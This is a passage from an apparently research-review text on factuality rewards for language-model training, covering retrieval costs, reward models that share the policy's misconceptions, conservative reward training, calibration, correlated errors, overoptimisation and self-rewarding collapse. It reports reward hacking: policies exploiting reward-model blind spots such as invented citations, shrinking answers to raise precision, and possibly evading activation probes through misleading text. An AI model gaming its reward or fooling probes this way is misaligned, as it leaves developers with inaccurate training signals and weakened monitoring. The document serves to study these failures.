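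A local index can remove the delay of live web searches. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), training a search agent took 457 seconds with a local Wikipedia corpus and 6,018 seconds with live Google searches, and the local version was about 1.9 percentage points less accurate. A local index would probably save less time for a factuality verifier, because retrieval took only 21 of VeriScore's 104 seconds in the VeriFastScore measurements, and the language models took the rest. Li and colleagues used a local Wikipedia index for their preparation, but their FActScore timings include an external search service, so part of the gap they measured comes from that difference.

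Local retrieval also needs enough hardware. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a study of medical answers, the fastest local retriever took more than five hours on one computer to find evidence for 27,751 claims, roughly the number in a single KLCF training step.

The same study spent $15.19 on 2,708 claim checks by a GPT model, or about half a cent each. This is cheap for evaluation, but at that price a training step the size of KLCF's would cost about $150 and a full run about $61,000. Human checking would cost over $2,000 per step, at the estimate of $4 per answer that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite.

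Searching less often also saves money. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is not high, and reuses the evidence within each group. The Qwen3-8B version makes about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for earlier verifiers. It also had the best balance of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims among the search-based methods on both benchmarks.

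This verifier runs fewer searches partly because it judges high-confidence claims from memory, so it loses some of the independence of an external check. Prasad and colleagues suggest a similar combination for future work, with a probe supplying most rewards and a more expensive verifier taking over when the probe is uncertain. As verifiers become cheaper, the practical choice may be how often to search.

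### Claims that Wikipedia cannot settle

A reward model can score any claim, including one that no available document confirms or contradicts. Such claims are common in KLCF's preparation data. The table shows the share of each base model's claims that the verifier labelled "not enough info" after searching Wikipedia.

| Source of the questions | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWiki-Gen, based on Wikipedia articles | 38.0% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
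| LongFact-Gen, detailed questions written by GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 17.3% | 16.5% |
| ELI5, requests for explanations | 15.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The share is highest for LongWiki-Gen, even though its questions come from Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia covers these subjects but often lacks the specific details in the models' answers.

Undecided claims are probably false more often than decided ones. Among the 7B model's claims that received a clear verdict, 21% contradicted Wikipedia for LongWiki-Gen and 5% for ELI5. LongWiki-Gen, which had the higher rate of known errors, also had more undecided claims. The larger models had fewer undecided claims, as would be expected if some of these claims were made up.

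The reward models' training and test data contained only claims that could be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia, so the 7B model's accuracy of about 82% applies only to such claims. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every claim. If the policy makes claims similar to the base model's, more than a third of the reward model's scores on LongWiki-style questions will be for claims that can't be settled using Wikipedia, and its accuracy on those is untested.

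Some indirect evidence suggests that these scores do more good than harm. KLCF raised the 7B model's precision on the LongWiki test from 36% to 49%, and that measure gives no credit for undecided claims. A reward model that strongly favoured invented details would be unlikely to produce this result. But the result doesn't show whether the reward model gives high scores to true details that Wikipedia omits. Researchers could test this by checking a sample of undecided claims against the wider web and comparing the verdicts with the reward model's scores.

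Web search would settle many of these claims, judging by Prasad and colleagues' data. Gemini left 11.6% of Gemma's claims undecided, counting those where its two checks disagreed. The models and questions differ from KLCF's, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Verifiers can also score undecided claims, but usually by a fixed rule. VeriScore rejects them, and Binary RAR lets them pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues also discarded training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, so their policy was not trained directly on the least documented subjects. A reward model can be used on these subjects, and it can score a likely detail higher than an unlikely one.

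When Zheng and colleagues asked several models to judge claims without searching, the models returned verdicts on many claims but did not reliably detect which ones lacked support. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on another, while Qwen3-8B accepted about 90% on both. After training to verify claims with search, Qwen3-8B accepted 42% and 36%. The models that judged without searching had no special training as reward models, so KLCF's reward models may do better. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true.

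### Facts newer than the model

A reward model that starts from the same base model as the policy also lacks knowledge of events after pretraining. If a country has since elected a new president, the reward model will probably score the former president's name higher than the new president's, while a verifier with current documents would do the reverse. The policy can't recall the new name either, but training with the verifier could still teach it to abstain or to say how recent its information is.

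Labels can correct some of a model's outdated information. Li and colleagues checked claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, while the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so their reward models may have learned that some claims had become false. But the labels cover only claims that the base model generated, so they help little with new facts that never appeared in its outputs.

Li and colleagues say this limit is deliberate, and suggest adding retrieval or human-annotated data when a task needs outside knowledge. They have tested KLCF only on questions that the policy answers without documents. If the policy could read current documents, a reward model without access to them might penalise it for correctly reporting new information.

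A local index or a set of saved web pages also goes out of date, but a developer can update it without retraining a reward model, and the verifier can use the new facts immediately.

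## Whether a reward model can catch errors the policy also believes

A reward model that shares the policy's outdated knowledge can also share its false beliefs about facts that have never changed. It then gives those errors a high score, and training reinforces them. On subjects where the base model has almost no knowledge, the reward model's score is a guess. Correctness labels can make these guesses more cautious, but they do less to correct shared false beliefs.

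### Shared false beliefs

Under Kang and colleagues' reward of +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, stating a claim that is true with probability p earns 5p − 3 on average. Suppose a common misconception has a 0.1 probability of being true, but the reward model scores it at 0.9:

- Reward the policy receives: 5 × 0.9 − 3 = 1.5
- Reward the claim deserves: 5 × 0.1 − 3 = −2.5

If the reward model shares the policy's misconception, stating it gets a positive reward and leaving it out gets 0. The policy therefore learns to state the misconception, whereas an accurate reward would have trained it to leave the claim out.

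This kind of training makes a policy more honest, in the sense that its output includes claims the base model treats as true and omits those it treats as doubtful. The training makes the policy more correct only where the base model is right.

Even perfect calibration would not remove the problem, because it limits how many claims with a given score are false but does not show which ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reward model scores ten claims at 0.9 each, and nine of them are true. If a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, stating all ten earns 9 × 2 − 3 = 15 points, so the policy should state them all. A verifier with the right documents would identify the false claim, and the policy could earn 18 by leaving it out.

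Li and colleagues accept a trade-off between honesty and correctness in KLCF, and rely on its Wikipedia labels to correct some of the base model's errors. The labels should reach even firmly held misconceptions on the training questions. A falsehood the base model states in half its answers is almost certain to appear in at least one of the eight sampled answers. If Wikipedia contradicts it, the reward model is trained on it with the label "false". KLCF uses the same questions for reinforcement learning, so the correction can reach the policy. Beliefs about other subjects are harder to correct. On separate test claims, training on the labels removed less than a fifth of the errors the base model made with a few examples in its prompt.

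### Firm errors are the hardest to detect

A reward model could still catch misconceptions it has no labels for if its activations distinguished them from facts. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They distinguished errors caused by misleading associations from errors caused by missing knowledge. For example, a model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because his name often appears near "Chicago" in pretraining text. If asked where an obscure person was born, it may produce a plausible city because it lacks the answer.

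To sort the errors, the researchers gave each model 12,293 incomplete factual sentences to finish. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as depending on something the model associated with the subject. Llama completed 3,506 sentences correctly, made 1,406 errors of this kind, and made 7,381 errors that depended less on the subject.

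Probes trained on labelled examples could tell correct answers from errors due to missing knowledge, with an AUC of up to 0.93 on Llama, where 0.5 is guessing. For errors due to association, the best probe reached only 0.69. The model's probability for its answer had an AUC of 0.86 for errors due to missing knowledge and 0.49 for errors due to association.

Errors of association are also more common on well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's completions for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% for those with the most, where they were almost a third of all errors. A reward model that relies on these signals would therefore miss errors mainly on subjects where the base model is usually reliable.

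Training on labelled errors of association also generalised poorly. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced such errors, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind, compared with 82% when the errors came from missing knowledge. Errors of association resemble correct recall partly because the researchers chose errors that depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. The tests also used short completions and fairly small models.

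Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar weakness using a different definition. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers mean the same as the model's wrong main answer. Among nine Qwen and Llama models tested on SciQ, a set of science questions, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

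The table gives the range of AUCs for separating correct answers from each kind of error, across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. Each probe was trained and tested on the same question set.

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
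| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Consistency is no better than guessing on these errors. The probes do better here than in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a model can repeat an error without a strong association behind it. The probes' results support labelling at least once, although every method loses accuracy when the model is consistently wrong.

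### When the reward model has to guess

How a reward model scores an unfamiliar input depends on the examples it was trained on. Kang and colleagues (NAACL 2025) argue that when a training example requires knowledge the base model lacks, fine-tuning cannot easily teach a rule that connects the input to its label. Fine-tuning can still reduce the training loss by teaching the model to predict whatever label is typical of unfamiliar examples. If a share q of those examples are labelled "true", the constant score that minimises the usual logarithmic loss is q. The researchers call this prediction a "blind guess" and expect the model to fall back on it for unfamiliar inputs.

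They first tested the idea with ordinary answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over options A to D in the first version's training data, and split evenly between B and C in the second's. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, each version's predictions approached the mix of letters it had been trained to give for unfamiliar questions.

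The same thing happened with two reward models trained to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For familiar questions, both were trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For unfamiliar questions, one was trained only on right answers and the other only on wrong ones. As test questions became less familiar, the first increasingly rated answers as correct and the second increasingly rated them as wrong, regardless of whether the answers were actually correct. Kang and colleagues found this pattern on both MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions.

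Suppose a true claim is rewarded with +2 and a false one with −3. If the reward model can't judge an unfamiliar claim and just guesses that it is true with probability q, the policy receives 5q − 3 for making it. Every invented detail then adds about 1 point to the policy's reward if 80% of the unfamiliar training examples were labeled "true", but subtracts about 2 if only 20% were.

### Making the guess a cautious one

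Kang and colleagues argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. If the reward model rejects a true claim, the policy leaves it out and loses the 2 points it could have earned. If the reward model accepts a false claim, the policy states it, which should score −3, and learns to invent similar claims. Overestimates can also do harm more often on unfamiliar subjects, where a larger share of the details a policy produces are false.

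A developer can make the reward model more cautious by choosing who writes its training examples. Answers from a stronger model contain true facts that the reward model's base model has never learned. The reward model sees unfamiliar claims with the label "true" and learns to approve unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues' remedy is to collect the examples as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model to perform the task.
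2. Sample answers from it.
3. Label the claims in those answers as true or false.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled claims, starting from the same base model.

When the subject is obscure, the model that writes the examples mostly makes things up. Most claims unfamiliar to the reward model are therefore labeled "false", and it learns to score unfamiliar claims low. Kang and colleagues call such a reward model conservative.

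They compared it with a standard reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 examples per task, labeled using FActScore, and the reinforcement learning was otherwise identical. The table shows the average share of facts in the final answers that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
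| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The conservative reward model produced about three times the gain of the standard one on biographies and about four times on plots. On unfamiliar prompts, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward, while the conservative one did not. Both versions of reinforcement learning led to about the same number of true facts, but the conservative version led to fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

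The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of familiarity. Llama 2's samples also resemble the policy's own writing more closely than GPT-3.5's do, and that resemblance could itself make the reward model more accurate. The MMLU and TriviaQA experiments isolate the effect better because only the labels on unfamiliar examples changed. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so the policy may have learned some of FActScore's errors.

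KLCF uses much of the same method, since its labelled claims also come from the base model. Li and colleagues add a further push towards caution by repeating each refuted claim three times and discarding many supported ones, which cuts the ratio of supported to refuted claims from about 21 to 1 in the 14B model's data to 2 to 1 in the training set. However, they leave out claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. Kang and colleagues' FActScore labels had only two values, so unsupported inventions about obscure people would have counted as false. Without such examples, KLCF's reward model gets less training to score unfamiliar claims low.

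A reward model can guess cautiously by giving lower scores to claims about subjects that the base model doesn't recognise. This doesn't help with misconceptions the reward model shares with the policy, because those are about subjects the base model does recognise.

### Why balanced accuracy misleads

With an accuracy of about 83% on balanced tests, KLCF's larger reward models would wrongly reject many true claims when false ones are rare. When false claims are common, the claims they accept become unreliable instead. Suppose a reward model accepts 83% of true claims and rejects 83% of false ones. If a share t of all claims are true, the share of accepted claims that are true is

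0.83t / (0.83t + 0.17(1 − t)).

| Share of all claims that are true | Share of accepted claims that are true | Average value of an accepted claim at +2/−3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 1.89 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.15 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 55% | −0.25 |

When 90% of claims are true, almost all the claims the reward model accepts are true. When only 30% are true, about a third of the accepted claims are false. Below about 24%, accepted claims do more harm than good on average, and the policy would do better to omit them all.

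A figure of 30% is realistic for hard questions. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B had a precision of 30% on Factory-Hard before training. That measure counts claims that Wikipedia doesn't support as wrong, so the true share of correct claims may be somewhat higher.

Errors from missing knowledge are easier to detect than firm misconceptions, so a reward model may do better than 83% on obscure subjects. But if only 30% of the claims were true, even a reward model that judged 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly would accept a set of claims that was only 79% true. Graded scores can reduce this problem if the reward model learns to lower all its scores on subjects where most claims are false, as conservative training encourages it to do.

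### Confidence before and after post-training

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on which version of the model does the scoring. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. When confidence was 70%, the most common answer was correct about 70% of the time.

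They explain this calibration as a side effect of pretraining. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could reduce its training loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. Pretraining should make such simple improvements, provided the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts to write. Long reasoning makes this prediction harder, and the base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned before answering. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning also disrupted calibration.

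*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the instruction-tuned models in their usual chat format. The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their confidence was a worse indicator of which answers were right.

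P(True) also depends on whose text the answer appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the tuned models identical answers, either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message. P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. A developer who uses P(True) as a reward should therefore present the policy's claims as someone else's text.

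These results favour starting a reward model from a base model, as KLCF does. Supervised training on labels also seems less harmful to calibration than reinforcement learning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models overconfident, while supervised models were much better calibrated. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems made it more confident even when its answers were wrong.

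A model's accuracy alone does not show how well it recognises its limits. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often. Some of this difference may come from how developers trained the models to abstain, but the difference is still a reason to test candidate reward models on their own errors as well as on general knowledge.

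### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A reward model from a different family might catch misconceptions that the policy's own family shares. There is good evidence that models are lenient towards their own errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each writer's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of another model's errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

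Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing the proposed answer did not help much. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. Interpreting an image is different from recalling a fact, but the result suggests that a second attempt by the same model may not be an independent check.

Models are usually better at checking answers from another model family than at checking their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. They measured how much accuracy rose when only the answers a judge accepted were kept. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and usually largest when they judged answers from another family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.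 The largest gains came on mathematical and logical tasks, so the benefit for factual recall may be smaller.

Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence about facts. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations detected that model's self-consistent errors with an AUC of 0.83. When other models read the same answers, probes on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B both reached 0.87, while probes on 3-billion-parameter models from either family reached 0.81. In this test, using a larger model helped more than using one from a different family.

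Other studies have found much more overlap between models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a legal test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

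These figures are compatible with the 9.6%, because they cover only questions both models got wrong. Suppose a second model fails on 30% of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then share 18% of the first model's errors. A more accurate second model catches many errors because it answers those questions correctly, but when it is also wrong, it often gives the same wrong answer.

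A second model can also penalise the policy for correct answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because the marking model accepted errors it shared with them, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers where its own were wrong. Used as a reward, these marks would train the policy to drop facts that the reward model has wrong.

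Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the Colombian law questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer about as often if the questions have four options. Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

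Using a reward model from another family can also interfere with conservative training, which works because claims unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the examples. If the policy writes the examples and has learned facts that the reward model hasn't, the training data will contain unfamiliar claims labeled "true", as GPT-3.5's answers did. A larger reward model that has learned nearly everything the policy has should avoid this, but it would cost more to run.

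## Whether the learned reward stays accurate as the policy is trained on it

A reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it scores, and training changes those answers. Developers train the reward model on examples written before reinforcement learning begins. The policy then learns to produce answers that score well, including some that score higher than they should. If training goes on too long, it leads to overoptimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while performance on the true goal stalls or gets worse.

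Suppose a reward model scores most claims accurately but tends to rate as true any claim that names a journal and a year. If 1 in 100 of the policy's early answers contains an invented citation, this weakness barely affects the reward model's accuracy on a test set. But those answers score above their group's average, so each update makes them more common. Soon the reward model is scoring many answers of a kind that was rare in its training data.

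*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a student model that learns from a teacher model's scores. Pathological responses were rare at first, but the teacher scored them highly, so training made them more common until performance collapsed. Excluding these responses from the updates let the student recover, and a student that started from cleaner responses avoided the collapse.

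### How far training can go before the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's scores, which counted as the true reward. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

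R(d) = d(α − β log d),  where d = √KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the initial policy, so d measures how far the policy has drifted. α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it as the policy drifts. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level when KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

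A small decrease in β makes the true reward peak much higher and at a much larger KL. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when KL is 20, and lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to 3.1 at a KL of 106. In the experiments, larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to a higher true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

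The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Gao and colleagues consider a reward that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, the real share of any increase in the measured reward is

Var(true reward) ÷ (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, half of the increase in the learned reward is an increase in the true reward. Training is then less effective than it appears, but the true reward never falls. Since it did fall in the experiments, the errors must have followed some other pattern. A factuality reward model may therefore work despite many scattered misjudgements but fail because of one class of false claims that it reliably accepts.

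Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Letting the policy drift beyond about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Increasing the data tenfold, from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000, raises this limit only from 9.2 to 11.5. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%.

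Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward.

All these studies used rewards for general preference, so their constants do not carry over to factuality. But they show that a reward model's accuracy before policy training poorly predicts how much training it can support.

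### What happens when truthfulness is the only reward

Li and colleagues tested KLCF on factual questions by training Qwen2.5-14B with different parts of the reward switched off. The table shows results on LongWiki, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles, and on the difficult Factory questions. Recall is the approximate measure used in VeriScore, with K set to 32 for LongWiki and 64 for Factory. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

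| Factual rewards used | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Factory precision | Factory recall | Preferred on Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.314 | 0.239 | – |
| Checklist recall and precision | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.266 | 0.243 | 81.5% |
| Checklist recall and precision, truthfulness (main version) | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.350 | 0.296 | 65.5% |
| Checklist precision, truthfulness | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.435 | 0.241 | 22.9% |
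| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.492 | 0.243 | 15.3% |

Training with the truthfulness reward alone raised LongWiki precision from 0.435 to 0.724 but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369, which corresponds to a drop from roughly 21 supported claims per answer to roughly 12. On Factory, GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers in 15.3% of comparisons.

This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Precision against outside documents rose on all four of the paper's test sets, so a higher truthfulness reward still went with more accurate claims. The policy mainly exploited the reward's lack of credit for detail. Policies trained on external verifiers can also learn to say less. However, Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the reward model's training claims and judged claims in the tests, so some of the gain in precision may reflect errors shared by training and testing.

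The low preference rate on Factory is also hard to interpret. On that benchmark, recall did not fall and precision rose by more than half. The averages imply that answers shrank from about 50 claims to about 30, while supported claims stayed at about 15. The policy had apparently removed mostly unsupported claims, yet GPT-4.1, which ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, usually preferred the longer originals. It also preferred the checklist-only policy's answers 81.5% of the time, although their precision was lower than the base model's. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to favor coverage over accuracy. On LongWiki, by contrast, the policy's answers clearly lost supported facts.

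The checklist counteracts this by paying for each verified fact that an answer includes. Suppose a checklist has 11 items, and an answer has 20 claims with an average truthfulness score of 0.9. Adding a checklist fact that the reward model scores at only 0.5 has two effects in the main version:

- The recall part rises by 0.25 × 1/11, or about 0.023.
- The truthfulness part falls by 0.5 × 0.019, or about 0.010.

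Including the fact therefore raises the total reward, and would still raise it slightly if the reward model scored the fact at zero. With truthfulness as the only reward, including the same fact lowers the reward by 0.019, with nothing to offset the loss. Most of the incentive to include the fact comes from the recall part. Checklist precision does not penalise omissions, and the policy trained on checklist precision and truthfulness still lost much of its recall on LongWiki.

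The checklist is also harder to exploit than a truthfulness score, because its items are fixed and Wikipedia supports them. A policy cannot raise its recall reward by inventing plausible details on other subjects. It could still exploit mistakes by the model that compares answers with the checklist. That model was right on 73 of 81 English test questions.

During the main run, the average truthfulness reward rose from about 0.85 to 0.95. This could mean that more of the claims were true, that the policy had learned to make claims the reward model overrates, or both. The reward model's accuracy of about 83% was measured on a fixed test set, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Verifying a sample of the final policy's claims would show whether the reward model was still accurate on them.

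### Whether probes still work after training on them

A common objection to training on a model's internal signals is that the training may make them unreliable. A probe that reads these signals is useful because it reveals something the model's text may not. If the policy is rewarded for scoring well on the probe, it may learn to do so without becoming more truthful. Developers would then have an inaccurate reward and lose a tool for monitoring the model.

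A policy could evade the probe by changing its activations or by writing text that the probe scores incorrectly. RLFR uses a frozen copy of Gemma, which prevents only the first method. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire reply that this safeguard, together with checks that the text is natural and specific, made the intended behaviour easier to learn than evading the probes. They accept that this could change with more training.

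Over 360 training steps, the policy fixed or properly retracted a growing share of its hallucinations, as measured by Gemini's grading. Most of the improvement came by step 300, but the share it fixed was still rising at the end. This is the best evidence presented that the learned reward stayed accurate, since overoptimisation would eventually have reversed the trend.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses can also exploit errors in a reward, even without training. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among responses from the original Gemma, success kept rising up to 256 candidates. If a probe had badly overrated some rare kind of response, it would have been more likely to select such a response as the number of candidates grew. Gemini judged both results, so neither would reveal errors that Gemini and the probes share.

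The researchers also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained policy's own activations. They had the probes choose the best of 32 responses, using activations from the original Gemma in one case and from the trained policy in the other. The shares of hallucinations fixed and retracted were essentially the same, so a developer can run the probes on the policy itself without keeping a second model in memory. The test used one training run, and the probes read the same text in both cases, so it provides little evidence about whether the policy had learned to write misleading text.

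Prasad and colleagues also looked for unwanted changes in the policy's answers:

- The number of claims per answer was 63.4 after training and 63.6 before. With corrections inserted as the policy wrote, it fell to 59.1.
- Scores on standard tests changed little. The largest drop was 2 points, on MMLU.
- The policy drifted 10% to 20% further from the original on unsupported claims than on supported ones, though this varied widely between runs.

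Unlike the KLCF policy trained for truthfulness alone, this policy could not raise its reward by leaving claims out, because the reward never scored its original answers. For the same reason, the result may not extend to a probe that scores whole answers directly. Such a probe would be under more optimization pressure, and the policy would have more ways to exploit it.

A result from robot control shows that an informative internal signal can still make a poor reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model with internal features that tracked the task and seemed to be associated with success. Choosing actions that scored higher on these features raised the internal reward, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, and controlling a robot is very different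 from recalling facts, but a probe's test accuracy would not reveal this kind of gap between reward and actual success.

### When the policy's own confidence is the reward

KLCF and RLFR keep their reward models fixed during training. Many label-free methods instead compute the reward from the current policy, so each update changes the reward as well as the answers. In majority voting, for example, the policy answers a question several times, and answers that match the most common one receive a reward of 1. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the policy give it more often, so it is more likely to win the next vote.

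He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how quickly this happens. Suppose the most common answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. If training continued to the best possible policy for the current vote, the probability would become

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three such rounds. Real updates make only part of this change each round, but as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, they still lead to a policy that always gives its initial majority answer.

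The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting as the reward matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards based on confidence or voting and tuned the main settings of each. Nearly every version eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

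How each reward failed depended on its formula. Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually. A reward for the probability of the whole output favoured very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

He et al. also trained on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, the policy only became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. Training on problems where the policy was wrong could still help with other problems, perhaps because the same habits of reasoning apply to both. Training on facts offers less of this benefit, since becoming more certain of one person's birthplace doesn't help with another's.

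Other studies found the same rise and fall. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the reward and the drift both jumped as accuracy on held-out mathematics problems collapsed. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that majority voting improved a 4-billion-parameter model at first but quickly collapsed after 50 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the labels from voting became less accurate before performance dropped. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels, which suggests that those labels were the main cause of the drop.

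These experiments used mathematics problems and some logic puzzles for training. Science questions are closer to factual recall, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on them using either majority voting or self-certainty as the reward. Both rewards collapsed. The only stable combination was majority voting with a model specialised in mathematics, trained on mathematics problems. With the same model and problems, self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps.

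The evidence from open-ended factual questions comes from two comparison runs by Li and colleagues. The first used Intuitor's self-certainty reward on the KLCF training questions, with a penalty for drift. After about 400 steps, LongWiki precision had risen from 0.532 to 0.580 and recall was unchanged, so there was no collapse. The second used P(True) as the reward. Precision on LongFact, a set of detailed factual questions, rose from 0.685 to 0.718, but recall fell from 0.614 to 0.232, and the trained model's answers had a win rate of only 8.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

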